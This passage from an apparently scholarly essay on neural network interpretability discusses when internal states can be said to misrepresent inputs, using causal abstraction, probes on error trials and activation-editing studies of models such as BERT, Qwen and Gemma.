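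This is the disjunction problem again, now for an account based on both what a state does and what it correlates with. M\* captures the state's causal role perfectly, including on the two pairs where M fails. Saying that the network misrepresented the grin and the grimace therefore requires a reason to prefer M even though it fits the network less well.

### Reasons to prefer the less exact description

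Geiger and colleagues suggest that a larger system might treat the network's wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them. M would then describe an ideal that these corrections move the network towards. This is a good reason to treat M as the standard of correctness while the network is in training and its mistakes on grins and grimaces change its weights. The reason is much weaker once training has stopped and nothing else corrects the network.

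Another possible reason is simplicity. M\* is M with an exception added, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that attributing simpler algorithms to systems may generally lead to better predictions. They cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn compact solutions, and that general methods sometimes gradually replace memorised answers during training. But simplicity cannot be the only consideration, because M\*, unlike M, correctly predicts what this network does with a grin and a grimace.

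The advantage of a simpler description should show up on new inputs. Researchers usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, or after more training. If a child solves the task by following M and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we can expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which identifying a model's internal variables helped predict its behaviour on variants of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in another currency, such as Turkish lira.

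A network's behaviour on new inputs can also be evidence against misrepresentation. If the network confuses grins with snarls and laughs as well as with grimaces, then reading the state as "the mouths look alike" is a simple way to predict its behaviour on new faces, and the state would be right about the mouths. If the network confuses only grins and grimaces, that is better evidence that the state represents sameness of expression and is sometimes wrong.

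Geiger and colleagues think that whether an explanation is good depends partly on the goals and background knowledge of the people who use it. If the choice between M and M\* also depends on these, then so does the question of whether the network contains an internal error. That would not meet the standard Steve wanted in the dialogue, where a system could be wrong regardless of how anyone else interprets it.

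### When any network implements any algorithm

The choice of algorithm is much less constrained if the researcher may use any translation. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task that stores only two intermediate results: whether the shapes match and what the final answer will be. No variable records whether the faces match, but the faces match exactly when those two results are equal, so a suitable translation can recover B₂ from them. Under that translation, the circuit implements M. However, to set B₁ to 0, an experimenter has to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its final answer, which is far more than changing one stored value.

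Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If translations can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation vector would produce each possible output;
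- the network is large enough, and suitably ordered, to contain the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that use values the network or the algorithm could produce from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally use. The second and third assumptions roughly explain why it holds. Each input produces different activations, so a sufficiently complex translation can identify the input from them and assign whatever value the algorithm gives its variable. Every output can also be produced from some vector at every layer, so the translation can map an altered value to a vector that produces the output the algorithm requires. The uniqueness of activations, which made information hard to destroy in the strict sense, therefore also makes it easy to find an algorithm in a network that has learned nothing like it.

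Sutter and colleagues also searched for such translations in practice. They scored each translation by how often the network, after an intervention, gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. On a version of the same-or-different task, linear translations scored much lower at the third layer of a small trained network than at the earlier layers, but a flexible non-linear translation scored almost perfectly at every layer. The most complex translations scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

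They then had language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear translations fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and fitted it perfectly when the weights were random. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the experiments went beyond it.

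The main danger in explaining errors is that several algorithms can fit the same wrong answers. In one, the network wrongly represents a grin and a grimace as the same expression, and later steps process this result correctly. In another, the network compares the faces correctly, but a later step reverses the answer for that pair. If we treat the network's actual outputs, including its mistakes, as the task, the theorem provides a translation for each algorithm, as long as the network is large enough. We therefore can't use unrestricted translations to tell whether a state is false or is correct but misused by later layers.

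The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues argue that this relies on an assumption about how networks encode information, and that without that assumption there is no principled way to weigh a translation's complexity against its fit. Their results do show that complexity is informative. During the largest Pythia model's training, simpler translations became sufficient, and linear ones came close to a perfect fit only when training was complete.

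Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since each translation lets an experimenter control its behaviour. But they argue that not every such description explains much, because a translation that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to predict its behaviour on new inputs. They also point out that the translations can be very hard to find. When Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies its first input and does the rest in one step, even their non-linear translations scored only about 50%, although the theorem implies that a perfect one exists.

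### Does representation require the possibility of error?

For Millière and Buckner, the capacity for error is what distinguishes a representation from a mere causal effect. Yetman leaves it out of his account. He gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state R of a system to represent a feature z:

- **Information:** R carries information about z.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use this information.
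- **Behaviour:** using it enables behaviour related to z that is robust, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it.
- **Role:** R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

None of the conditions involves success or failure. Yetman is responding to Shea's claim that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. He imagines navigating with an accurate map of Toronto, but with its north pointing south, and turning right only half the times the map indicates. He would reliably get lost with the same map that someone else uses to reliably arrive. Whether the map explains success or failure therefore depends on the procedure for using it.

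Harding can accept this example because she calls misrepresentation one source of failure among others. Her definition also concerns what happens when the rest of the system interacts with a state in the usual way, and reading a map backwards is not the usual way to use it. The example is harder for her if the traveller always reads the map backwards. Even then, the conventions of the map's maker settle which way is north, whereas an activation vector has no maker to set such conventions. If the later layers always read the vector "backwards", that is the usual way of interacting with it, and its content has arguably changed.

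Yetman's other map, described earlier, is mostly false but still guides a driver who stays on the highways. A defender of Shea could reply that the driver succeeds because the part in use is correct, and that the false part would explain why the driver got lost after turning into a side street. Harding could say that, relative to the task of driving on highways, the map's errors about other streets are not in use and so explain nothing.

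Yetman anticipates that second reply and objects to tying representations to tasks. A map of Toronto helps to explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two points in the city. If the map represents the streets only relative to one journey, it cannot explain the others. This is a problem for narrow tasks, although a researcher could stipulate a broad one, such as getting around Toronto.

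Yetman's own account is also partly relative, because its first condition uses mutual information, which has no definite value until someone specifies a range of inputs and how often each occurs. Landau and Keren have a different reason to doubt that one can assess content independently of any task. They hold that what a state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on what the system does with that state.

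Yetman's remaining objection is that knowledge is surely a representational state, yet it cannot misrepresent, because nobody can know something false. Harding can reply that we use the word "knowledge" only for successful cases. Someone who knows that it is raining has a belief that would have been false if the rain had stopped. Philosophers who deny that knowledge is a kind of belief would reject this reply, but Harding can also say that her criteria apply to parts of a system, not to what a whole person knows. Yetman restricts his own account similarly.

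Yetman's four conditions do not determine when a state misrepresents its input, even if he is right that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it. In the network that confuses grins with grimaces, the internal state carries information about whether two expressions are the same, and the network uses this information to produce robust behaviour. The same is true of the feature "the same expression, or a grin with a grimace". The state satisfies the four conditions for both features, but it is wrong about a grin and a grimace only if it represents the feature "the same expression".

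## What a probe shows on inputs the model gets wrong

Once a researcher has settled on a property and its true labels, a probe can help diagnose a model's errors. The researcher first trains the probe on inputs chosen without regard to whether the model gets them right, and checks that it predicts the property on held-out inputs. They then run the probe, without retraining it, on error trials, which are inputs where the model's output is wrong.

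For the "waltzes" error, this would mean training a part-of-speech probe on words that can be nouns or verbs, in sentences that BERT judges correctly as well as in sentences that it misjudges. If the probe works, its readings on the misjudged sentences could point to any of three diagnoses:

| Reading on error trials | Suggested diagnosis | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the true label | A fault downstream of the vector | The probe detects information that the network never uses |
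| Mostly one particular false label | Misrepresentation | The vector holds only a guess |
| No better than chance | No usable information about these inputs | Some of the vectors are right and others are wrong |

The mixture in the last row is easy to miss when a property has only two labels. Suppose a model errs on 100 words, 50 because the vector was false and 50 because a later layer went wrong even though the vector was right. The probe will be right on 50 of the 100 words, which is the accuracy expected from guessing. Its probabilities can distinguish a mixture from missing information. Confident readings, half of them false, suggest a mixture, while readings near 50% for every word suggest that the information is missing.

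Chance-level probe performance also means different things depending on which inputs are tested. If the probe performs at chance on unselected inputs, the activations lack information that this kind of probe can use across the whole task. If it succeeds on those inputs and performs at chance only on the ones the model gets wrong, the activations carry the information, which can be called absent only for a narrower task made up of inputs like the ones the model got wrong.

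Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, carried out the first step in detail but not the second. They fine-tuned two transformers, BART and T5, on texts that describe changing situations, including transcripts of a text adventure game, and trained linear probes to predict facts such as whether a chest was empty. In the game, the T5 probe got every fact right for 96.9% of the objects (or pairs of objects) but recovered the complete situation only 53.8% of the time. Small errors add up, so 20 independent readings that are each 96.9% reliable would all be right only 53% of the time.

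The models' continuations of the texts also contained errors, and Li and colleagues left open whether errors in the underlying states caused them. Answering that would require checking whether the probe's false readings and the bad continuations occurred on the same texts, and whether their content matched. If a probe wrongly indicates that an apple is still in the chest, and the model then describes someone taking the apple out, the false state would explain the mistake, but a false reading about the door would not.

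### Error trials are a biased sample

A probe's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on inputs the model gets wrong, because those inputs tend to be hard or unusual. Villuri and colleagues gave models some premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Qwen3-4B judged 93.2% of them correctly, and a probe on its activations got 95.0% right. But on the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged, the probe got only 63.4% right.

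These figures imply that the probe made 30 mistakes on the model's 82 failures (37%) and another 30 on its 1,118 successes (3%). The 30 inputs that both the probe and the model got wrong are the best candidates for misrepresentation. But some conclusions may be confusing, so that the probe and the model's later layers go wrong on them for different reasons.

Selecting only the inputs a model gets wrong can also change how often each label occurs. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) studied Basque, in which noun endings mark both number (singular or plural) and case (the noun's role in the sentence). They removed these endings from sentences and trained a recurrent network to restore them. On words for which the network chose the right ending, a classifier could predict number from the network's hidden state with 95.0% accuracy, while always giving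 the more common answer would have scored 67.3%. A new classifier trained only on words for which the network chose the wrong ending predicted number with 74.7% accuracy and case with 69.7%.

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the network's state largely encodes the required information even when the prediction is wrong. The classifier's 74.7% accuracy on the words the network got wrong is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they give no baseline for those words. If 70% of them were singular, for example, the classifier would have beaten always answering "singular" by only 4.7 percentage points.

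Training on failures alone creates a more serious problem, because the classifier can learn to reverse the network's mistakes. Suppose the network's only error were to swap "-a", a singular ending, with "-ak", the plural ending for the same case. Every failed word whose state favoured "-a" would be plural. A classifier trained on failed words would learn this rule and predict number perfectly, even though the network's state favoured the wrong number every time. The real network's errors were more varied, but any regularity in them would help the classifier in the same way.

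In a better design from the same study, Ravfogel and colleagues trained another classifier on both the network's successes and its failures, to predict whether the nearest verb was grammatically connected to the word. They then scored the two groups separately. In sentences with the verb "da" ("is"), a linear classifier was right on 70.2% of the successes but only 56.2% of the failures. Always giving the more common answer would have been right for 62.4% of the words overall, so on the failures the classifier may have done worse than this rule, which ignores the activations. This suggests that linearly usable information about the connection was often missing or false when the network failed. A classifier with a hidden layer was right on 69.3% of the failures, so the gap depends partly on the choice of probe.

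### When the model guesses

A guess can look like a false state or like a correct state that the model ignored. Suppose a model must say whether a word is a noun or a verb, but it extracts nothing useful from the input and an irrelevant fluctuation determines its answer. Over 1,000 trials, it is right about 500 times. A probe trained to predict the model's answers will find the guess in the activations. On the 500 or so error trials, the guess is false by definition, so anyone who looked only at those trials would seem to have found about 500 misrepresentations.

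Suppose the researcher instead trains a probe to predict the true label, again using only the error trials. With two labels, the true label on these trials is always the opposite of the model's guess, so the probe can score 100% by detecting the guess and reversing it. A probe trained on the true labels of all 1,000 trials would score only about 50%, because the activations contain no usable information about whether the word is a noun or a verb. From the 100% score alone, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model represented the word correctly on all 500 error trials but did not use that representation.

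Researchers therefore need to train one probe on the true labels and another on the model's answers, both on a mixture of successes and failures. Even that may not be enough. If the model works out the answer on 80% of trials and guesses between two labels on the rest, it is right 90% of the time, and all its errors are guesses. A probe for the true label can score 90% just by detecting the model's answer, and it will output the false label on every error trial.

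Researchers can reduce this problem by taking activations from a layer before the answer has formed, or by probing for an intermediate property, such as the part of speech of "waltzes", instead of the answer. They can also balance the trials so that half are errors, because a probe that merely detects the answer will then be right only half the time.

### Arithmetic: two answers in the same activations

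Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, balanced their trials in this way. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, additions such as 327 + 471. It got about 1% of them wrong, and nearly all the wrong answers had an incorrect hundreds digit. They assembled 800 additions, half of which the model had got wrong, and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. They trained separate probes to predict the hundreds digits of the model's answer and of the true sum.

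In the last few layers, the best answer probes were right about 92% of the time, and the best truth probes more than 90%. Half the trials were errors, so even if all of a truth probe's mistakes fell on error trials, it would be right on about 80% of them. By the same reasoning, an answer probe would find the model's wrong digit on at least 84% of error trials.

The same vectors therefore support both a true and a false reading. By the truth probe, the vector is correct and the error arises in later computation, while by the answer probe the vector itself is false. We learn little from the false reading about what caused the error, because the last few layers lead directly to the output and so must contain whatever answer the model is about to give. A false digit would explain the error only if it appeared earlier and influenced the later computation.

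A probe that recovers the true sum may not show that the model computed it, because a sufficiently powerful probe could find the two numbers in the activations and add them itself. Sun and colleagues tested this by training probes on layer 5 to predict the digits of the two numbers. These probes were 88% to 100% accurate, yet probes for the sum succeeded only in much deeper layers. If the sum probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded wherever the numbers were easy to read. This is good evidence that they weren't, although the later layers might store the numbers in a form that is easier for a probe to add.

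Because the trials were balanced, errors made up half of the probe's training data, compared with about 1% of the model's answers, so the probe could learn what this model's errors look like. If the wrong digit were usually one too high, and the vector also showed that the sum was close to a multiple of 100, the probe could correct the answer without finding any state that stood for the true digit. Sun and colleagues are cautious for similar reasons, and suggest that the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the result that the model's output layer may not fully decode.

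The truth probes also transferred less well than the answer probes. When Sun and colleagues applied probes trained on plain additions to word problems that the model solved in ordinary prose, the best answer probe reached 87% and the best truth probe 69%. In another experiment, they used a probe to flag 178 wrong steps in the model's solutions to word problems, then told the model that each step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation. The model corrected only 21. A probe may be able to extract the right digit from activations that the model cannot easily use.

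### Failures in long contexts

Guessing is easier to rule out when there are many possible answers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), the prompt assigns a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each assignment. It then asks for KEY1's word. There were about 50 possible words, and with 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right on 20% of trials.

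Karim and colleagues excluded failures in which the model gave an answer outside the 50 words, since it may only have failed to recognise what kind of answer the prompt called for. Using the remaining failures, they trained a linear probe to predict the right word from the final layer. The probe was correct 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

They trained this probe only on error trials, but it could not gain much by reversing the model's answer. Knowing that one of 50 words is wrong raises the chance of guessing the right one only from 1 in 50 to 1 in 49. The result with 512 tokens of filler is even easier to interpret, because the model got every trial wrong and 97% of the trials met the criterion for inclusion, so selecting failures removed almost nothing. The probe's accuracy was 39.0%, lower but still far above chance.

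The prompt asks about the key that came first, so the probe could succeed by finding the earliest listed word, even if the activations don't link that word to KEY1. Prompts that asked about either key at random would show whether the probe relies on word order or on that link. In a harder version of the task, the prompt assigns several words to the same key in turn and asks for the first. The linear probe's accuracy there was 35.4% with 256 tokens of filler and 12.4% with 512. Because accuracy falls as the distance grows, a fault in the model's last step probably does not explain all the failures.

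Karim and colleagues describe these failures as cases in which the available information, I(V;H), exceeds the used information, I(V;Y), where V is the right word, H the activation vector and Y the model's choice among the 50 words. Strictly, any failure would fit this description, because the activations almost surely preserve the whole prompt, including the right word (about 5.6 bits if the 50 words are equally likely). The probe's result is more informative because it shows what a linear decoder can extract. Karim and colleagues estimate that the model's choices provide at least 0.64 bits of information about the right word across all trials, and that the probe's predictions provide about 3.35 bits on the failures. They treat the second figure as a rough guide, because selecting failures may change the initial uncertainty about the right word.

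### Sorting failures one at a time

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used probes to classify individual failures. They used questions from a planning benchmark, such as which facts could ever become true and what an action would change. They trained a linear probe on Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared its prediction with the model's judgement of the same answer. If both were wrong, they labelled the case "latent absent". If only the model was wrong, they labelled it an "externalization failure".

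On average, the probe was right 66% of the time and the model 50%. Externalization failures made up 32.0% of all cases and latent-absent cases 18.0%. The remaining two figures follow by subtraction:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

These numbers are very close to those expected if the probe's success were unrelated to the model's, which would be 33% externalization failures (0.66 × 0.50) and 17% latent absent. The overall split therefore mostly reflects the probe's accuracy, and would look much the same if the model had answered at random. The averages cover several model sizes and eight kinds of question, so the relationship could be stronger within some sizes or kinds of question. The probe was especially accurate (88%) on questions about what an action would change, and 45.0% of those cases were externalization failures.

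"Latent absent" is also a misleading name for a single wrong prediction. If a usually accurate probe confidently outputs a false label for one input, the model may be misrepresenting that input, but the probe could equally be wrong. A single case cannot establish that the latent is absent.

Huang and colleagues tested whether their categories predicted what would help the model. They gave the largest Qwen3.5 model a complete list of the possible facts or actions in each problem. They predicted beforehand that the list would help most with latent-absent cases, where the model supposedly lacked the information. The list corrected 14.3% of the latent-absent failures and 12.2% of the externalization failures, a difference well within chance. If the labels identified two different causes, we would expect the list to help more with one group than the other.

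### A badly placed threshold

When a probe recovers the true label on error trials, the error may arise in the model's last step. Villuri and colleagues also gave their 1,200 logical conclusions to Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested. It answered "YES" to every one, so all 600 invalid conclusions were error trials and its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its middle layers was right 89.8% of the time, even on argument forms that were not in the probe's training data.

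This looks like a clear case of a model that has the right answer internally and does not use it. But Villuri and colleagues also examined the scores from which the model chose its answer. Like other language models, it computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The margin is the difference between two of these:

m = logit("YES") − logit("NO")

When the choice is between these two words, the model answers "YES" if the margin m is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, so it always answered "YES", but the margins tended to be larger for valid conclusions. A random valid conclusion had a larger margin than a random invalid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the probe's ranking. Most of the information about validity reached the model's output scores, but it was lost in the answers because the threshold of zero was too low.

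Raising the threshold from zero to about 2.9 increased the model's accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Villuri and colleagues chose the threshold using 29 forms of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each form. The change recovered 31 of the 40 percentage points by which the probe had beaten the model, without access to the activations. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it centred the margins on zero and left their ranking largely unchanged.

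Villuri and colleagues use the margin to distinguish three situations. If the margin ranks the inputs well but lies almost entirely on one side of the threshold, the problem is calibration. If a probe ranks the inputs well but the margin does not, the final layer does not use information that is present in earlier layers. If neither ranks them well, they call the information absent, in the same weaker sense as for the ant's long paths.

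A threshold cannot explain every gap between a probe and a model. When Qwen3-4B was told to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, it ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones only 3% of the time under one version of the prompt. It separated the two groups almost perfectly but swapped the letters, so changing the threshold could not fix the error. Qwen3-8B failed differently, giving 113 responses with neither "YES" nor "NO". Counting these as error trials would lower its measured accuracy without showing anything about how it represents validity.

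Given this finding, some of the externalization failures in the planning study could be threshold errors. Huang and colleagues compared their probe with the models' stated judgements, and a model that always gave the same verdict would be 50% accurate if half the proposed answers were valid. The margins would show how many of the failures were threshold errors. The failures in long contexts are harder to explain this way, because the model had to choose among 50 words and no single threshold determines that choice. However, a general bias towards recent words could have a similar effect.

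Villuri and colleagues also found that part of their probe's success had little to do with logic. When they removed the premises from the input, a probe still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 82% of the time, probably because many of the invalid ones sounded implausible. When the invalid conclusions were rearrangements of the words in the valid ones, this figure fell to 59%, but a probe on the full input still reached 92%. Those cases are better evidence that the activations represent whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

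The problem was worse when the models wrote their own conclusions. Villuri and colleagues tried to predict whether Qwen3-4B's conclusions were correct, using either a probe on its activations or a classifier that used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length. The classifier ranked correct conclusions above incorrect ones 95% of the time, while the probe did so 82% of the time. Many of the incorrect conclusions were fragments, so they could be identified by their form.

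### Information that does not predict failure

A probe can detect a relevant fact on almost every trial where the model makes an error, even if that fact doesn't explain the error. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. In five setups using Qwen and Llama models, a linear probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals, ranking an altered one above an original at least 98% of the time.

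Some of these planted errors led to a wrong final answer, and the models recovered from others. The probe's score did not predict which would happen. It ranked the failures above the recoveries between 47% and 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. The activations registered the planted error as clearly when the models recovered as when they failed, so finding it registered in the failures does not show that the models failed because they ignored it.

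Goel and colleagues then had the models redo the earlier step and replaced the planted answer with the new one. The probe signalled an error in 32–39% of the problems, down from 96–100%. The models' final answers did not become more accurate, because the change made correct answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. Goel and colleagues claim only that a probe can decode the planted error. They leave the question of whether the models use this information to experiments that alter the activations directly.

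## What changing the activations shows

Changing the activations can test whether a network misrepresents an input, as well as whether it uses a representation. If a vector represents something false about the input and the rest of the network relies on it, correcting the vector should improve the output. It is difficult to correct the vector without changing anything else.

### Ablate, modify, correct and control

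Harding defines interventions by their effects on probes. Let a be an edit that turns the vector h into a(h), g a probe for the property Z, and k a probe for another property Y. H is entropy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each condition must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the downstream system.

| Condition | Requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) | The reading of Z becomes less certain |
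| Modify towards q | D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h)) | The reading of Z moves towards a chosen label distribution q |
| Correct | The same, with q as the true label distribution | The reading of Z moves towards the truth |
| Control | D(k(h) ‖ k(a(h))) ≈ 0 | The reading of Y stays almost the same |

An edit counts as an ablate, modify or correct intervention only if it also meets the control condition for every property other than Z.

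The true distribution for "waltzes" gives "noun" a probability of 1, so the divergence is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives "noun". An edit that raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.8 reduces the divergence from 3.32 bits to 0.32 bits, and so meets the correct condition for that probe.

The control condition guards against side effects of the edit. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". An experimenter then removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT gives the two verb forms about the same probability. This doesn't prove that BERT was using that information. If the edit also scrambled the information about the sentence's grammatical structure, BERT may have been unable to identify which noun was the subject.

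Under Harding's test, a model uses information about a property if removing that information (ablation) makes the output worse in an expected way. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, removing the information about grammatical number should bring the two closer together. If the model instead gives "was" 99%, its output may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with number. It is also useful to try the edit on inputs where the property is irrelevant, because any damage to the output there suggests that the edit changed something else.

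Her test for misrepresentation is whether a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way. She recommends using inputs that the system gets right to test for use, and inputs that it gets wrong to test for misrepresentation.

No experiment can check every other property, so Harding suggests controlling for any that feature in a plausible explanation of the behaviour, and preferring small edits. Experimenters can also compare the side effects with those of random edits of the same size. Edits to early layers are harder to interpret, because later layers may compensate for them or turn them into strange behaviour. For these edits, she suggests looking at how the prediction changes at each later layer. Experimenters can estimate the prediction at a layer by applying the model's own output layer to that layer's activations.

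### Applying the test to "waltzes"

Suppose that probes at some layer predict part of speech well across the CoLA sentences, but all classify "waltzes" as a verb. The experimenter edits the vector until they classify it as a noun, while keeping predictions of other properties, such as the tense of "danced", unchanged. If the vector's misrepresentation of the word caused the error, BERT should now give "grammatical" a higher probability. If the probability does not rise, this explanation fails Harding's test for that vector, although another part of the network might still misrepresent the word.

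A rise is harder to interpret because the test ignores the probes' output before the edit, so it also covers edits that strengthen an already correct reading. Suppose the probes already gave "noun" a probability of 0.9, and BERT's error came from a later layer that gave too little weight to part of speech. Raising the probability to 0.99 might compensate for that and correct the answer. Taken literally, the test would then count the original vector as a misrepresentation.

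An edit can also help by erasing a false reading without supplying the true one. Changing the probabilities from 0.9 for "verb" and 0.1 for "noun" to 0.5 each meets the conditions for both ablation and correction. An improvement would suggest that the false reading was doing harm, but only raising the probability of "noun" further would test whether later layers can use the true one.

### Three ways to make the edit

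The simplest method is to swap in the activations from another input. To correct the vector at "waltzes", an experimenter might run BERT on "John danced minuets across the room" and copy the vector at "minuets", which can only be a noun, into the original sentence. The network really produces this vector, so the swap avoids the problem of unnatural activations. But besides differing in how easily they can be mistaken for verbs, the two words name different dances and differ in how often they follow "danced", so the swap could fix the answer by changing one of those properties. Harding notes that pairs of inputs differing in a single property are available only in simple settings.

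Swapping also depends on the network representing the donor input correctly. If BERT misrepresents "minuets" too, the swap replaces one false state with another. A correct output for the donor sentence makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since a false state does not always cause a wrong output. Harding adds that the swap shows what happens when the network represents this input as it represented another. This differs slightly from what we want to know, which is what would have happened if the network had represented this input correctly.

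Null-space projection removes information. The experimenter trains a linear probe and deletes the part of the vector that the probe relies on. For a probe that uses a single direction w of length 1, the edit is

a(h) = h − (w·h)w

The experimenter then trains a new probe on the edited vectors and repeats the process until no linear probe succeeds. This approximates an ablate intervention, so it can test whether the network uses the property but cannot correct a misrepresentation. Because it targets only linear probes, a non-linear probe can often still read the property afterwards. Even linear probes can often recover it at a later layer, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024). And if the network stores the parts of speech of "waltzes" and "danced" along overlapping directions, deleting one damages the other. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same probes but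 pushes the vector across the boundary between two labels, which approximates a modify intervention.

The third method takes gradient steps against a probe. It calculates which small change to the vector would most reduce the probe's loss on the desired label, makes that change, and repeats:

h ← h − α∇L(h)

Here L is the loss and α is the step size. If the desired label is the true one, this approximates a correct intervention. It also works with non-linear probes. But it usually relies on one probe, and the quickest way to change that probe's reading may be to alter something the network ignores or something unrelated to the property. Harding proposes adding a penalty to the loss for changing the readings of probes for other properties.

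Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well these edits work in BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door" and tried to change the number of the subject ("boy") without affecting the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). They checked the results with separate probes, trained on different sentences. In BERT's final layer, on scales where 1 is perfect, the most reliable settings scored:

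| Method | How fully it changed the subject's number | How well it preserved the other noun's number |
|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Gradient steps (three versions) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |

No method came close to fully meeting Harding's conditions. The gradient methods balanced the two scores best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did in layers 10 to 12, so which method to use depends on which layer one edits.

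The low score for null-space projection may be partly due to how it was measured. For a perfect score, the checking probes had to assign equal probability to singular and plural, but Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The probes were never trained on vectors that encode no number, so their outputs for such vectors may be unreliable.

### Repairing a false state or installing a new one

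The main objection to using corrections as evidence is that an edit can improve the output without correcting a wrong representation. It might instead supply information that the network never had, or push the network directly towards the right answer.

An invented example shows how alike these cases can look. A vector has two numbers, x and y, and the network answers "grammatical" when a score computed from them is above zero. An experimenter edits the vector for "waltzes" in three such networks:

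| What the edit does | Usual value of x | Score | Edit to (x, y) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs a false state | 1 for nouns, −1 for verbs | x + y | (−1, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Installs missing information | 0 for every word | x + y | (0, −0.5) to (1, −0.5) | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Writes the answer directly | 1 for nouns, −1 for verbs | y | (−1, −0.5) to (1, 0.5) | −0.5 to 0.5 |

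All three networks change their answer to "grammatical", but only the network in the top row had made an error because of a false reading of "waltzes".

In the installation case, x has the same value for every word, so it carries no information about part of speech. The layers above would respond to x if it varied, but the layers below never change it. A probe trained on x across many sentences would reveal this by doing no better than guessing.

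Harding's "correct" condition does not reveal when a representation is absent. The condition must hold for every successful probe, so if no probe succeeds, any edit meets it trivially. The test for misrepresentation therefore makes sense only after an experimenter has established that the activations carry the information.

In the network where the edit sets the answer directly, x carries the information and has the wrong value for "waltzes", but the score doesn't depend on x. The edit works only because it also changes y. This could easily happen if nouns in the probe's training data mostly appeared in sentences with a high y, so that the probe learned to rely on both numbers. Setting x to 0 on sentences that this network judges correctly would expose the problem, because the score would stay the same. In the network where the edit repairs the state, setting x to 0 changes the answer for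 the vector (1, −0.5) from right to wrong.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar in a real model. They tried to make Alpaca-7B's answers more truthful. The model's attention layers contain 1,024 components called heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and had added a fixed vector to each. Wang and Veitch found that this edit worked much better on the chosen heads than on 16 random ones, which seems good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

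But they then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the edit on pairs of true and false answers. The optimised edits were often as effective at random heads as at the chosen ones, and about as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. A single head was enough in five cases, and none of those five heads had a high probing accuracy.

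Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that the edited place encodes the behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had likewise found that where a tracing method located a memorised fact was unrelated to where editing it succeeded. Wang and Veitch's edits were optimised on examples of true answers, so they could add information about which answers to favour. Similarly, the unrestricted translations that Sutter and colleagues studied can fit an algorithm to a network that never learned it. A small edit along a direction fixed in advance is less able to add information, so it is better evidence of a repair, provided that the tests for information and use also succeed.

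### Properties further from the output

An edit that repairs a representation is easier to tell from one that writes in the answer when the edited property is several steps from the output. If the edited state stands for the answer itself, both kinds of edit should produce the same result. An intermediate property can have different consequences in different inputs, so the two kinds of edit can produce different results.

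For example, moving BERT's activations for "waltzes" towards "noun" should make it more likely to accept "John danced waltzes across the room". The same edit should make BERT less likely to accept "John waltzes across the room", because treating "waltzes" as a noun leaves that sentence without a verb. An edit that only pushed BERT towards "grammatical" would make it more likely to accept both sentences.

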